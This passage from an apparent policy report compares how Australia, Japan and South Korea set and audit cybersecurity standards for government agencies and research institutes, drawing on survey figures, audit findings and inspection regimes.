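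One troubled department can't represent the whole government, and there has been little since to compare it with. The Australian National Audit Office's *Recent performance audit reports tabled in the Parliament of Australia* lists ten audits published between 24 June and 28 September 2026. None had the stated objective of assessing compliance with the Essential Eight. The closest was a July audit of whether the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade had achieved the expected benefits from a programme to harden its diplomatic network.

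The Australian National Audit Office also checks computer systems when it audits agencies' accounts, which gives a broader but shallower view. Its *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2025–26* covers 27 of the largest federal bodies. Of its 86 findings, 61 concerned IT controls, and nearly two-thirds of those were about security, such as unauthorised access to systems or data. The auditors did not rate any of them as a significant risk, and the total number of findings had fallen from 118 a year earlier. But 85 per cent of the findings were left over from previous years, so agencies were often slow to fix problems they knew about.

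### What agencies tell ASD

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) surveys federal bodies every year and publishes the combined results. In 2025 it received answers from 180 bodies, 94 per cent of those it asked, according to its report *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). The 180 included all 101 non-corporate entities, which have to answer. The other 79 were corporate entities and government companies, which ASD only encourages to take part.

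Agencies report which controls they have, and their answers determine their maturity levels. ASD does not name agencies in the results because it believes attackers would use the information to pick targets, so the survey cannot show how Geoscience Australia or CSIRO is doing. The table gives the percentage of bodies at Level 2 or higher on each measure.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
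| Office macros | 64 | 68 | 81 |
| Backups | 70 | 59 | 67 |
| Patching operating systems | 46 | 51 | 62 |
| Patching applications | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| User application hardening | 48 | 37 | 49 |
| Application control | 57 | 36 | 48 |
| Administrators' privileges | 40 | 31 | 46 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54 | 23 | 34 |
| **All eight** | **25** | **15** | **22** |

The 2025 figures describe the position on 30 June of that year. ASD plans to deliver the 2026 edition by the end of 2026.

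An agency needs Level 2 on every measure to reach Level 2 overall, so the overall share can't be higher than the share for the weakest measure. In 2025 that was multi-factor authentication, at 34 per cent. Even if every agency fixed that, the overall share could not exceed 46 per cent, because only that many met the requirement for administrators' privileges.

The overall figure is nonetheless much higher than it would be if the measures were unrelated. Suppose that an agency's success on one measure had no connection with its success on the others. The expected share of agencies that passed all eight would then be the product of the eight rates:

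0.81 × 0.67 × 0.62 × 0.56 × 0.49 × 0.48 × 0.46 × 0.34 ≈ 0.007

Twenty-two per cent of agencies, or about 40 out of 180, met every requirement. If passing one measure had no bearing on passing another, only 0.7 per cent, or about one agency, would have done so. The same agencies therefore tend to pass on measure after measure. Of those that met the multi-factor authentication requirement in 2025, about 65 per cent also met all the others. The proportion was the same in 2024, when far fewer agencies met the multi-factor authentication requirement.

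Some agencies may score well on all eight measures because they have the staff, money and leadership to carry them out. Generous self-assessment would produce the same pattern, since an agency that grades itself leniently on patching probably does the same on backups. The survey figures alone don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The 22 per cent figure combines bodies that must reach Level 2 with bodies that need not. Even if all 40 or so bodies that reached Level 2 were among the 101 under the mandate, around 60 per cent of those 101 would not have complied.

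The 22 per cent figure also includes agencies that reached Level 2 with the help of compensating controls, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*. Effective compensating controls should count, but the Department of Parliamentary Services had relied on ones that failed when auditors examined them closely, and other agencies may have done the same. The true share is therefore more likely to be below 22 per cent than above it.

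### How 92 per cent could be "effective"

Agencies also report each year on the whole of the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). In 2024–25, when 22 per cent of agencies reached Level 2, 92 per cent rated themselves "Effective compliance" overall, 8 per cent chose "Moderate" and none chose "Low", according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Assessment Report 2024–25*.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The Essential Eight is only part of technology, one of the PSPF's six areas. An agency with good locks, careful vetting and weak logins can do well on the PSPF overall, but one weak measure lowers its whole Essential Eight grade.

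Agencies rated themselves lowest in technology, where 79 per cent chose "Effective", 17 per cent "Moderate" and 4 per cent "Low", IDM reports. So at least 13 per cent of agencies were "Effective" overall but not in technology. No agency had a "Low" overall, even those with a "Low" for technology.

Even the technology rating is hard to reconcile with the Essential Eight results. Of the 100 non-corporate entities that reported, 79 rated their technology security as effective, but at most about 40 could have been at Level 2, the government's minimum for the Essential Eight. At least about 39 must therefore have given themselves an effective rating without meeting that minimum. The technology rating also covers other things, such as replacing old equipment on time, and ASD warns that the two reports use different methods. But a minister who saw only the PSPF rating could easily believe that an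 agency had met the Essential Eight minimum when it had not.

In the earlier 2021–22 reporting round, 98 per cent of agencies reported that they had substantially implemented the PSPF's requirements, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2021–22*. In the same round, ANAO notes, 76 per cent said they had not fully implemented the policy on cyber threats.

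The PSPF figures don't provide a reliable trend either, because the government keeps changing how agencies report. Until 2017–18, agencies reported only whether they complied. A review found that this encouraged a "tick-the-box" culture, according to iTnews' *Federal government cyber resilience almost unchanged after three years*, and the government replaced it with maturity grades. In November 2024 it replaced those grades with a form of compliance reporting again, with more emphasis on evidence than before.

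Few bodies outside the mandate take part. Eight corporate entities reported voluntarily for 2024–25, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Reporting*. There were 74 corporate entities that June.

### Why so few reach Level 2

Agencies can fairly object that ASD tightened the requirements in November 2023, after which the share at Level 2 fell from 25 to 15 per cent. ASD itself gives the change as the main reason the 2025 figure was still below that of 2023.

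The results for individual measures support this. The share of agencies at Level 2 for multi-factor authentication fell from 54 to 23 per cent in a year. Before the change, ASD had not specified which kinds of proof counted, and some agencies had used weak ones such as security questions. The share for application control fell from 57 to 36 per cent after ASD began to require a yearly review of the rules and the use of Microsoft's list of programs to block at Level 2. The share for backups also fell, because agencies now had to consider how much their work depended on all of their data, not just the data they had labelled important. Results for macros and both kinds of patching improved over the same year, so it seems unlikely that agencies were becoming careless about logins and backups.

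But the rule change accounts for a drop of only ten percentage points, and 75 per cent of bodies had missed Level 2 under the easier rules. ASD then left the requirements alone in 2024–25, and the share reaching Level 2 rose to 22 per cent, with gains on all eight measures, so agencies can evidently catch up if they get time.

The old grades were also too generous. An agency that protected its accounts with security questions was open to phishing in 2023, whatever its grade. The Australian National Audit Office had criticised the lenient grading in 2018, when it found that an agency could reach Level 3 for application control, then the recommended level, with only one of the five mandatory controls in place. The agency did not have to stop its users from switching the protection off. ASD could hardly have left the standard unchanged, but it could perhaps have kept the levels stable and published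 the tougher requirements as a new version with its own deadline.

Old technology is another common explanation. In 2025, 59 per cent of bodies told the Australian Signals Directorate that legacy systems had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71 per cent in 2024. Vendors no longer fix flaws in many of these systems, and some of the systems don't support modern login methods.

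Old systems can be only part of the answer, because just 59 per cent of bodies blamed them. Even if every body at Level 2 was among the other 41 per cent, at least 19 per cent of all bodies missed Level 2 without reporting trouble from old systems. Operating system patching, which unsupported systems affect most directly, was also one of the better results, at 62 per cent.

When ASD asked bodies for the main reason they still used legacy systems, 34 per cent named a lack of dedicated funding and 30 per cent the lack of a workable replacement. Yet in 2025, 91 per cent of bodies had planned work to improve security, and 83 per cent of those had funded it. About three-quarters of all bodies therefore had funded plans, more than three times the share at Level 2. Some of this work will have been unfinished, and some budgets may have been too small.

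Some shortfalls, however, were cheap to fix. The share of bodies that gave their administrators special security training every year fell from 51 to 45 per cent in 2025, even as training for ordinary staff became more common. Geoscience Australia's history also suggests that a small security budget can be an agency's own choice. Its leaders spent little on security because they did not think the agency important enough to need more.

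The last explanation, weak checking, probably matters more than the survey answers suggest, since agencies are unlikely to blame it for their own failures. In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office recommended that the government set up a programme to verify agencies' reports. The Attorney-General's Department, which ran the PSPF, replied that this was a matter for ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre. ASD replied that it was "neither a regulatory body nor a compliance reporting agency". The Department of Home Affairs supported the idea and offered to work on it with the other two.

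Three years later, the Australian National Audit Office found that the three bodies still had no way to verify agencies' reports. It also recommended that the government do more to hold agencies to account, which the bodies "noted" but did not agree to. A pilot to verify the reports is planned for the 2024–25 results, about seven years after the auditors first asked for such a programme.

ASD carries out detailed assessments of its own, but it assessed only seven high-priority bodies against the Essential Eight in 2024–25. At that rate, it would need more than 14 years to assess the 101 survey respondents covered by the mandate. It gave practical help to more bodies, through 26 projects to improve security at high-priority bodies and 39 shorter engagements.

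More testing would make the figures more trustworthy, but whether it would improve security depends on whether agencies fix the faults it finds. Geoscience Australia received an expert assessment in 2016, but its chief executive accepted the risks and the faults remained. The Department of Parliamentary Services tested its controls for its 2024–25 report and was still below standard on seven measures in 2026.

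The tax office is a more encouraging case. After its failures in 2014 and 2017, it began regularly testing its Essential Eight measures by a fixed method and reporting the results to senior managers. It also requires its contractors to report on their controls. ANAO now presents this as an example for other agencies, but does not say that the tax office has reached Level 2.

Scans by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) offer some support for regular outside measurement. Every quarter, ASD checks the parts of agencies' systems visible from the internet and sends each agency its results. In 2018, only 5 per cent of government internet domains had effective protection against forged email. By May 2025, 85 per cent did, and ASD reports almost continuous improvement in between. Part of the most recent increase came from a few agencies with many domains, and only 52 per cent of agencies had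 protected at least nine-tenths of theirs. Email protection settings are also much easier to change than the way thousands of people log in. But ASD could measure them without relying on what agencies chose to report.

Agencies also seem to respond well to narrow orders. During 2024–25 the Department of Home Affairs had five directions in force under the PSPF, including bans on products from DeepSeek and the Russian security company Kaspersky. Every agency reported full compliance with all five, according to IDM. For one of them, an order to join ASD's cybersecurity partnership, ASD's membership count provides an independent check. It shows that 99 per cent of non-corporate entities were members by June 2025. Joining a programme or deleting an app takes far less work than reaching Level 2, but it also leaves little room to argue about whether an agency has complied.

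## What do Japan's Common Standards require of research agencies, and what have audits found?

Japan's Common Standards require each public body they cover to grade its information by importance and protect it under a policy it writes itself. They bind the large national research institutes but not universities. The institutes' nearest Australian counterparts, CSIRO and ANSTO, are outside the Essential Eight mandate. Government auditors inspect the Japanese institutes, but Japan publishes much less about the results than Australia does. The most informative public figures come from a 2025 Board of Audit survey, which found 58 of 356 government computer systems vulnerable to cyberattack.

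### Five layers of rules

The Basic Act on Cybersecurity, passed in 2014, makes the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, responsible for security standards in public bodies. The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO), which replaced an office called NISC in July 2025, drafts the standards and oversees how agencies apply them.

The second layer is the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters' *Common Model of Information Security Measures for Government Agencies and Related Agencies* (2016), a short document of 23 articles. It requires every agency to appoint a chief information security officer, assess its risks, classify its information, train its staff and audit its own security. It contains no technical settings or patching deadlines.

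The third layer, the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters' *Common Standards for Information Security Measures for Government Agencies and Related Agencies* (2018), sets more specific requirements. The 2018 edition's eight chapters cover subjects ranging from the duties of senior officers to databases, wireless networks and the use of personal laptops for work. According to the document, the rules are common to all agencies because agencies share computer systems and information.

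Detailed guidelines under the standards list "basic measures" for meeting each requirement. An agency must take these measures or others that are at least as good, according to *The Guidance on Operations of Information Security Measures of Government Agencies* (Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, 2016). Japan treats equivalent measures as an ordinary way to comply, whereas Australia treats compensating controls, a similar idea, as exceptions that expire within a year.

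Finally, each agency writes its own policy, which must be at least as strict as the Common Standards. The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), a public body that tests product safety, is on its twelfth edition. Its 44-page information security standards, *情報セキュリティ対策基準* (2026), follow the national text closely. Seven consecutive articles cover the misuse of information, classification, storage, disclosure, transport, deletion and backup, in the same order as the 2018 Common Standards.

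Copying the national text is a reasonable way to comply, but it is little evidence that an agency has thought about its own risks. The Common Model also requires an agency to analyse the threats to its information and the damage they could do, and to adjust its measures when that assessment changes. Japan therefore combines a minimum with risk-based security, and an institute with unusually valuable research should go beyond the minimum. As in Australia, the institute largely decides how far to go.

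A ministry can require the agencies it supervises to refer to the ministry's own policy, so research institutes under different ministries may have somewhat different rules.

An agency can also make exceptions to its policy. The Common Model requires each agency to decide who may approve an exception and how, but sets no time limit. The Common Standards add rules for running the procedure, but the agency still makes the decision itself, as Geoscience Australia did.

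This layered design avoids the shifting grades of the Essential Eight because Japan can update the guidelines without changing the requirements above them. However, an agency's policy may lag behind the guidelines, and no published grade will show that it has.

### What has changed since 2018

The government's English translations are of the 2018 edition, which is out of date. NISC issued new guidelines, *政府機関等の対策基準策定のためのガイドライン*, in July 2021 and amended them in December 2022. Another full revision of the standards followed in fiscal year 2023 (April 2023 to March 2024).

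The FY2023 edition appears to be the latest full revision. The economy ministry (METI) used it as a reference for its draft list of security requirements for companies, *★３・★４要求事項・評価基準案一覧* (2025). The guidelines have changed since then.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) summarised the FY2023 revision of the Common Standards in a briefing for local governments, *NISC政府統一基準（令和５年度）の改定に係る対応について* (2023). The biggest change was to tighten the rules on outside suppliers. Agencies' contracts must now require suppliers, for the whole contract term, to control access to government information and to keep and monitor logs. The 2018 Common Model already contained a more general instruction to write security into contracts.

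Cloud services were another weak point. In 2018 the Common Model banned agencies from putting confidential information into services offered on standard terms and conditions, such as free online storage. The FY2023 edition also requires them to choose cloud services for confidential information from the list kept by ISMAP, the government's security assessment scheme for such services. By then, the government had extended ISMAP to independent administrative agencies, so this rule covers the research institutes.

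Under the revision, agencies also had to check new servers and computers for vulnerabilities before using them, and to check the settings of important software regularly. They were expected to design and restore systems on the assumption that attacks will happen. These additions bring the standards closer to the technical focus of the Essential Eight.

MIC's *政府機関等のサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準群の改定に伴う対応* (2024) lists six areas in which NISC amended the guidelines in July 2024: supply chains, internet-connected devices, software components, computers used outside secure areas, personal devices and the abuse of mail servers to relay email. On supply chains, MIC warns that foreign authorities might force a data centre to hand over data without fair and transparent procedures, and tells public bodies to decide in advance in which countries a cloud provider may store their information.

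Another amendment in September 2025 dealt partly with attacks that exploit DNS settings, which direct internet traffic to the right computers, as MIC's *ガイドライン改定（令和8年3月）のポイントについて* (2026) notes. In July 2026 the Headquarters adopted "unified standards" for critical infrastructure, which are easy to confuse with the Common Standards. They cover 16 sectors, such as electricity, finance and railways, but not scientific research.

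### One document's path through the rules

Suppose a scientist at a national institute writes a report on an unpublished satellite sensor design. The report first needs a grade for each of three properties: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (staff can get it when they need it).

The Common Standards have three grades of confidentiality. The highest is for information as sensitive as an official secret document. The middle grade is for other information that the government could probably withhold under its freedom-of-information law, and the lowest is for everything else. Integrity and availability have two grades each. The sensor report would probably get the middle grade for confidentiality. It might get the higher grade for integrity, because a wrong figure could ruin the instrument, and the lower grade for availability,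 because the project could continue without it for a day.

The agency must set handling restrictions for each of these grades, such as a ban on copying or a list of permitted readers. When the scientist sends the report to another agency, the report must carry its grade and restrictions so that the recipient knows how to handle it.

The 2018 standards also cover the computer that stores the report, with separate sections on checking users' identities, controlling which files they can open, managing administrators' rights, keeping logs and using encryption. An agency must also define secure areas in its buildings and decide what protection each one needs. If the scientist takes the report home on a laptop, the rules on transport and on devices outside secure areas apply.

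The institute might then hire a company to analyse the design. It must consider security when choosing the company, and since FY2023 the contract must cover access and logs. If the company or the institute wants to store the report in the cloud, the service should come from the ISMAP list. When nobody needs the report any longer, the institute must delete it in a way that suits the report's grade.

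Australia's Essential Eight covers few of these steps. ASD chose measures to block the ways attackers break in, while Japan's standards start from the information and cover its handling from creation to deletion. The Japanese approach helps with losses that involve no hacking, such as a contractor keeping files after a project ends. The Common Standards also have sections on software flaws, malicious software and targeted attacks, but these are a small part of a long document about management.

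The approach depends heavily on choosing the right grade at the first step. If the scientist gives the sensor report the lowest confidentiality grade, most of the later rules will require little protection for it, and staff could follow every rule and still expose the design. Researchers may be tempted to grade their work too low because a low grade makes it easier to share with colleagues. An intruder with an administrator's password can also ignore the labels.

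Compliance with this kind of standard is also harder to measure. An assessor can test whether a computer blocks an unapproved program, but whether a document has the right grade is partly a matter of opinion. The Common Standards have no overall maturity level that would let a minister compare one institute with another.

A file of AI model weights would go through the same grading process as the sensor report, because the Common Model applies to any information that staff handle officially in a computer system or on storage media. Under the standards, the institute would judge how sensitive the weights are.

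### Which research bodies the standards bind

The Common Standards cover ministries and other national administrative bodies, independent administrative agencies, and designated corporations, which are other public corporations that the Headquarters names individually. The large research institutes are independent administrative agencies, and most are "national research and development agencies", a type with long-term research goals.

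| Body | Main work | Legal form | Bound by the Common Standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIKEN | General science, including the Fugaku supercomputer | National research and development agency | Yes |
| National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) | Industrial technology, including AI | National research and development agency | Yes |
| Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) | Space | National research and development agency | Yes |
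| National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) | Communications, cybersecurity and AI | National research and development agency | Yes |
| Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear research | National research and development agency | Yes |
| National Institute of Informatics | Computer science and the national academic network | Part of an inter-university research institute corporation | No |
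| National universities | Teaching and research | National university corporations | No |

Japan's rules therefore cover more of the sensitive research than Australia's do. They apply to RIKEN and AIST even though both, like CSIRO, are separate legal persons. They cover the nuclear agency, two institutes that run major public supercomputers for AI, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an independent administrative agency. The government plans to strengthen the AI Safety Institute considerably, according to two lawyers, 清水 and 石川 (2026), in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*.

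NICT is unusual because it helps defend the government as well as having to follow its rules. It monitors about 300,000 unused internet addresses for signs of attack and trains security staff, according to slides by Daisuke Inoue, who heads one of its cybersecurity centres. In 2025 it added a research centre for AI security. NICT probably understands the standards better than most agencies, but this expertise does not guarantee good security in its other departments.

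Agencies bound by the standards can still be breached. JAXA was bound by them when it suffered the 2021–24 intrusions that appear in the National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025).

The main gap in the mandate is the national universities, which stopped being part of the government in 2004 and which the law treats separately from independent administrative agencies. The Basic Act asks them to make voluntary efforts on cybersecurity. The National Institute of Informatics, which trains large language models, has a similar status because it belongs to a corporation set up under the same law as the universities. It has released its main models publicly, so those weights need little protection, but the mandate would not cover an unreleased model.

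Universities have their own security rules. Kyushu University's *九州大学情報統括本部年報* (2026) describes a basic cybersecurity plan that its IT organisation carries out with other departments. In FY2025 its staff attended training for security managers and incident responders, and the university ran a phishing exercise. These activities are sensible, but the university decides how ambitious the plan is.

清水 and 石川 report that the government's plans for 2026 group universities with local governments, small businesses and hospitals as organisations that should share staff, knowledge and systems to improve their security. Sharing may help a small university more than an order it doesn't have the staff to carry out. But the plans treat a university that trains advanced AI models in much the same way as one that does not.

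As in Australia, contracts can extend the rules to a university that handles an agency's confidential data, but not to a model the university builds with its own money.

### Who inspects the research agencies

The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters' Common Model requires each agency to first conduct a self-check and an internal audit. Auditors must determine whether the agency's policy meets the Common Standards and whether staff follow it. The Common Standards also name roles that one person may not combine, so that nobody audits their own work.

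The minister who supervises an agency provides a second check. Ministers must include security in the goals they set for independent administrative agencies, evaluate how well the agencies have done and publish the result. The NCO reviews these evaluations and can advise the ministry. Goals for research institutes cover several years, and NICT's current plan, for instance, runs from April 2026 to March 2031.

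These evaluations cover everything an agency does and rely on the agency's own reporting. For example, for METI and the Digital Agency's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の令和６年度における業務の実績に関する評価*, officials started from IPA's self-evaluation and gathered opinions on it. They checked unclear points against IPA's performance reports and asked for more documents where necessary. This process might expose an exaggerated claim, but it is unlikely to reveal a weak password on an administrator's account.

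The third check is an audit by a body outside the agency and its ministry. Under the Basic Act, the NCO audits ministries on behalf of the Headquarters, and IPA audits independent administrative agencies and designated corporations. Parliament extended these audits beyond the ministries in 2016, after attackers stole about 1.25 million records from the Japan Pension Service, a public corporation that the earlier arrangements didn't cover properly. In August of that year, the Headquarters replaced the previous Common Model, which applied only to government agencies.

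IPA's management audits use visits and paperwork to examine whether an agency has the right rules and organisation and whether it follows them. In 2024 IPA invited bids from private firms to support long on-site audits. Bidders had to be on a government-backed list of qualified security auditors, and IPA excluded any firm whose contract it had cancelled in the previous three years for mishandling information.

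IPA also goes back to agencies after an audit, presumably to check whether they have fixed the problems. Its tender for help with these follow-up reviews (IPA, 2025) split the work into at least two contracts, one covering eight agencies. Japan has more than 80 independent administrative agencies, so the programme was sizeable but did not cover all of them.

Management audits have the same limits as other document reviews, so the NCO and IPA also run penetration tests, which simulate attacks on selected systems. A test can show that an intruder could exploit a flaw, or combine several minor faults to reach important data. It covers only the selected systems at one point in time, so an institute that passes may still have weak, untested laboratory computers.

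Between audits, the government monitors agencies' networks for signs of attack. The NCO runs a monitoring centre for ministries, and IPA runs one for independent administrative agencies and designated corporations. In FY2024 the government set aside ¥5.72 billion for IPA's next monitoring system, about 2.7 per cent of its total cybersecurity budget of ¥212.6 billion, according to its budget table, *政府のサイバーセキュリティに関する予算*. Monitoring can catch an intruder soon after a break-in, when an audit might be months away, but it does not prove that an agency has followed the Common Standards.

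Other programmes look for weaknesses continuously. The draft of the government's 2024 plan, NISC's *サイバーセキュリティ 2024（2023 年度年次報告・2024 年度年次計画）（案）について* (2024), includes searches for vulnerable systems visible from the internet, much like ASD's quarterly scans. It also includes protective DNS, which can block connections to known malicious sites and gives the government data about attempted attacks. The Digital Agency's *Cybersecurity* describes a 2022 trial that regularly collected security data from systems at several leading ministries, which the agency planned to extend across the government. Measurements like these would be more reliable than self-reports if they covered the research institutes as well as the ministries.

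In July 2026 the Headquarters adopted a policy on threat hunting, the search for intruders whom ordinary defences have missed. 清水 and 石川 report that this policy does include independent administrative agencies. The government will offer them training, practical exercises and its own analysis of attackers' methods. Threat hunting suits research institutes because a spy who wants their data has good reason to avoid detection.

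IPA is in a slightly awkward position because it is itself an independent administrative agency, like those it audits, and it shares a supervising ministry, METI, with AIST. Still, the audits have a legal basis and IPA brings in private auditors, so AIST cannot simply choose a friendly assessor. Outsiders would find the arrangement easier to trust if they could see the results.

The inspectors are also targets. The National Cybersecurity Office lists the 2023 theft of email from NISC, its predecessor, among its examples of serious attacks. The reports the office collects on every agency's weaknesses would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

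### What the audits have found

Japan does not appear to publish a yearly pass rate for research institutes or for independent administrative agencies in general, and it has no equivalent of ASD's yearly survey. Public information shows that IPA hires auditors and returns to agencies for follow-up, but not how many institutes met the Common Standards last year, which requirements they missed or how long they took to fix the problems.

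There are some defensible reasons for this. A list of weaknesses would help attackers, as ASD also argues, and the Common Standards have no overall grade that officials could easily turn into a percentage. But Japan could publish anonymous totals, such as the share of audited agencies with serious faults in access control. Without them, nobody outside the government can tell whether compliance is improving.

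The Board of Audit offers a partial substitute. It audits public spending and is independent of the cabinet, so it has less reason than the NCO or a ministry to present the standards as a success. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that the board's survey covered 356 information systems at 40 government institutions over the three fiscal years to FY2023. The board found 58 of the systems, at 12 institutions, vulnerable to cyberattack.

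That is about 16 per cent of the systems and 30 per cent of the institutions. The faults seem to have been concentrated in certain institutions. The survey covered an average of about nine systems per institution. If every institution had nine and the faults had fallen at random, about 32 of the 40 would have had at least one vulnerable system. Only 12 did, with an average of nearly five each. This could mean that a few institutions manage security badly across many systems, but the faults would also be concentrated if some institutions had far more systems in the survey than others.

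The vulnerable systems fell short of the government's standards on two basic controls, access rights management and password authentication. In the sensor report example, these controls determine who can open the file once it is on a server, so careful classification would achieve little without them. An employee who changes jobs but keeps access to old files creates a risk, as does a login that accepts a weak password. Logins and access rights were also the weakest areas in Australia's 2025 survey.

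The Japanese figures are not comparable with the Australian ones, though they look better. The Board of Audit counted vulnerable systems, while ASD counts organisations that miss any part of a demanding list. The other 298 Japanese systems may not have met every requirement of the Common Standards.

Money may not have been the main obstacle. The 40 institutions spent ¥880 billion on running and maintaining their systems during the three years, an average of ¥22 billion each. Much of that probably went on keeping services available, and the total does not show how much they spent on security. Still, removing old access rights and enforcing better passwords cost little compared with replacing a large computer system.

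The survey is also somewhat dated, because it ended in March 2024, before the latest changes to the guidelines and before the NCO took over from NISC. Most of it predates the FY2023 revision, so it can't show whether the newer rules have helped. The board urged the institutions to take measures based on the government standards, which they were already supposed to follow.

The biggest problem with applying the survey to research agencies is its sample, which The Japan Times describes as 40 government institutions "including ministries and agencies" without naming them. RIKEN, AIST or JAXA may have been among the 40, but the published figures give no separate result for research institutes. The survey is good evidence that some Japanese public bodies failed to apply basic controls despite a mandatory baseline, but it does not establish whether those bodies included the institutes most likely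 to hold advanced AI models.

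## How does South Korea's intelligence service oversee state research institutes?

The National Intelligence Service (NIS) writes the cybersecurity rules for South Korea's public institutions, checks the security equipment they buy, grades some of the institutions every year and investigates hacks. Government-funded research institutes, which are separate legal persons under a ministry or research council, follow these rules, and a specialised centre watches their networks for attacks. But the yearly evaluation has so far left out most of these institutes, and the public learns very little about how secure any of them is.

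### The law, the decree and the guidelines

The agency's authority comes from Article 4 of the National Intelligence Service Act, which lists its duties. This article is the legal basis for the yearly evaluation, according to the presidential AI committee's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026). Together with Article 56 of the Electronic Government Act, it also lets the NIS check security equipment.

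A presidential decree on cybersecurity work sets out the agency's tasks in more detail. The government issued it in December 2020 and amended it in March 2024. The decree names the National Intelligence Service (2024) as the body in charge, and these articles matter most to research institutes:

| Article | Subject |
|---|---|
| 7 | Which public institutions the NIS covers |
| 8 | Detailed guidelines |
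| 9 | Preventive measures |
| 12 | Institutions' checks on themselves |
| 13 | Evaluation |
| 14 | Security monitoring |
| 16 | Investigation of incidents |

The decree has no separate article for research institutes, which come under the NIS as public institutions within the scope of Article 7.

The NIS sets out the practical rules in its basic guidelines. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), which runs a national supercomputer, summarised an earlier edition for its own staff in *2017년 사이버 보안진단의 날 이행 실적 분석 (2/4분기)* (2017). Staff had to use passwords of at least nine characters that mixed letters, digits and symbols, and change them every quarter. Institutions had to keep access records for at least six months. Staff could not send work files through commercial email, and nobody could manage network equipment remotely except from specific approved machines. These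 rules are closer in style to Australia's Essential Eight than to Japan's Common Standards, which are mostly about managing information.

Kim (2026) reports in *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market* that the current guidelines took effect on 1 May 2026. According to Digital Today (2026), they require multi-factor authentication for remote workers and system administrators, and add measures for AI systems and private cloud services. Australia's Level 2 also requires multi-factor authentication for ordinary staff working in the office.

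The new guidelines also made an old target mandatory. An institution's security staff must now number at least 10 per cent of its IT staff, and it must spend at least 15 per cent of its IT budget on security, according to 방's ZDNet Korea article *국정원, 국가·공공기관 사이버보안 평가 강화* (2026). The Essential Eight has no such spending rule. A ratio is easy to check, and a security manager can cite it to the finance department. But an institute with ten IT staff can comply by employing one security specialist, who cannot be on duty every night. The spending ratio also doesn't measure whether the institute spends the money well.

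### Checks before a system goes into use

The NIS does some of its checking before an institution puts a new system into service. It examines the plans for an IT project in a security review. It also checks security products, network devices and quantum-encryption equipment in a separate process called security conformity verification.

For example, an institute might buy a firewall to filter traffic between its network and the internet. Before using the firewall, the institute must apply to the NIS for verification and fix any weaknesses found. If the firewall's configuration changes later, the institute must apply again. The law sets no penalty for skipping verification, but the presidential AI committee notes that doing so can indirectly count against the institute in evaluations.

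Checking products in advance is cheaper than replacing a bad one later, and a small institute may not have anyone who could test a firewall properly. The committee judges that these checks improve the systems institutions install but do not keep track of flaws that emerge once the systems are running. The institute has to patch those flaws itself.

The number of projects probably also limits how closely anyone can look at each one. South Korean public bodies run more than 10,000 projects a year that involve planning and building systems, worth about ₩1.6 trillion in total, according to another ZDNet Korea article, *대규모 국가·공공 정보화 사업에 N2SF 적용한다* (방, 2026).

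The NIS will soon have more control over which companies can sell cloud services to public institutions. These companies currently need both a certificate from the science ministry's scheme and verification by the NIS. 방 (2026) reports in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* that they will need only the NIS's verification from the second half of 2027. The NIS plans to set up a review committee with experts from industry, universities and research institutes to make its decisions more transparent and objective.

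### The yearly evaluation

Under Article 13 of the decree, the NIS evaluates institutions' cybersecurity once a year. Each institution first assesses itself, and NIS inspectors then check on site. This is stronger than the self-assessment Australia mainly relies on, but how much stronger depends on whether the inspectors test machines or mostly read documents. The presidential AI committee describes the evaluation as centred on procedures and set checklists, which suggests that it relies heavily on documents.

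The evaluation covers 153 bodies in 2026: central government agencies, provincial and metropolitan governments, public corporations and what Korean law calls quasi-governmental institutions. Research institutes generally fall into none of these groups. In 2027 the NIS will add local public corporations, education offices and "other public institutions", a residual category that includes some research bodies. In 2028 it will add about 220 smaller local governments and the institutions that local governments fund.

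Even then, the evaluation may not cover some of the most important laboratories. In January 2024 the government removed the main science and technology institutes from its official list of public institutions to free them from rules on hiring and budgets. The NIS could still evaluate them under its own decree, but the announced expansion does not clearly include them.

Until now the NIS has published three grades: excellent, average and poor. It is moving to five, adding "good" below the top grade and "vulnerable" at the bottom, and will also publish each institution's security staffing and budget. The finer grades should make it easier to distinguish institutions with serious problems from mediocre ones, but outsiders still won't be able to tell from them which controls failed.

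The grade affects how the government rates the institution, but a bad one brings no fine. For public corporations and quasi-governmental institutions, cybersecurity is now worth 0.6 points in the yearly management evaluation, up from 0.25, according to 방's article. A separate evaluation of how they protect personal data is worth up to 0.4 points. The NIS also sends the cybersecurity results to the finance and interior ministries and reports them to the cabinet, according to Seulgi Son of Digital Today (2026).

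The same management evaluation offers up to 1.5 bonus points for results from using AI, two and a half times the weight of cybersecurity. An institution's leaders could reasonably conclude that the government cares more about adopting AI than securing it. Research institutes outside the management evaluation can't gain or lose any of these points, so the NIS could threaten them mainly with publicity and pressure from their ministries.

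The published results contain almost nothing about research. No provincial or metropolitan government received the top grade in the 2025 evaluation, according to *부산경남 공공기관도 사이버 보안 비상…국정원, 2천100여 곳 점검*, a report by the broadcaster KNN (박, 2026). No similar figure appears to exist for research institutes, nor does any equivalent of the Australian survey's measure-by-measure results.

### One institute's check on itself

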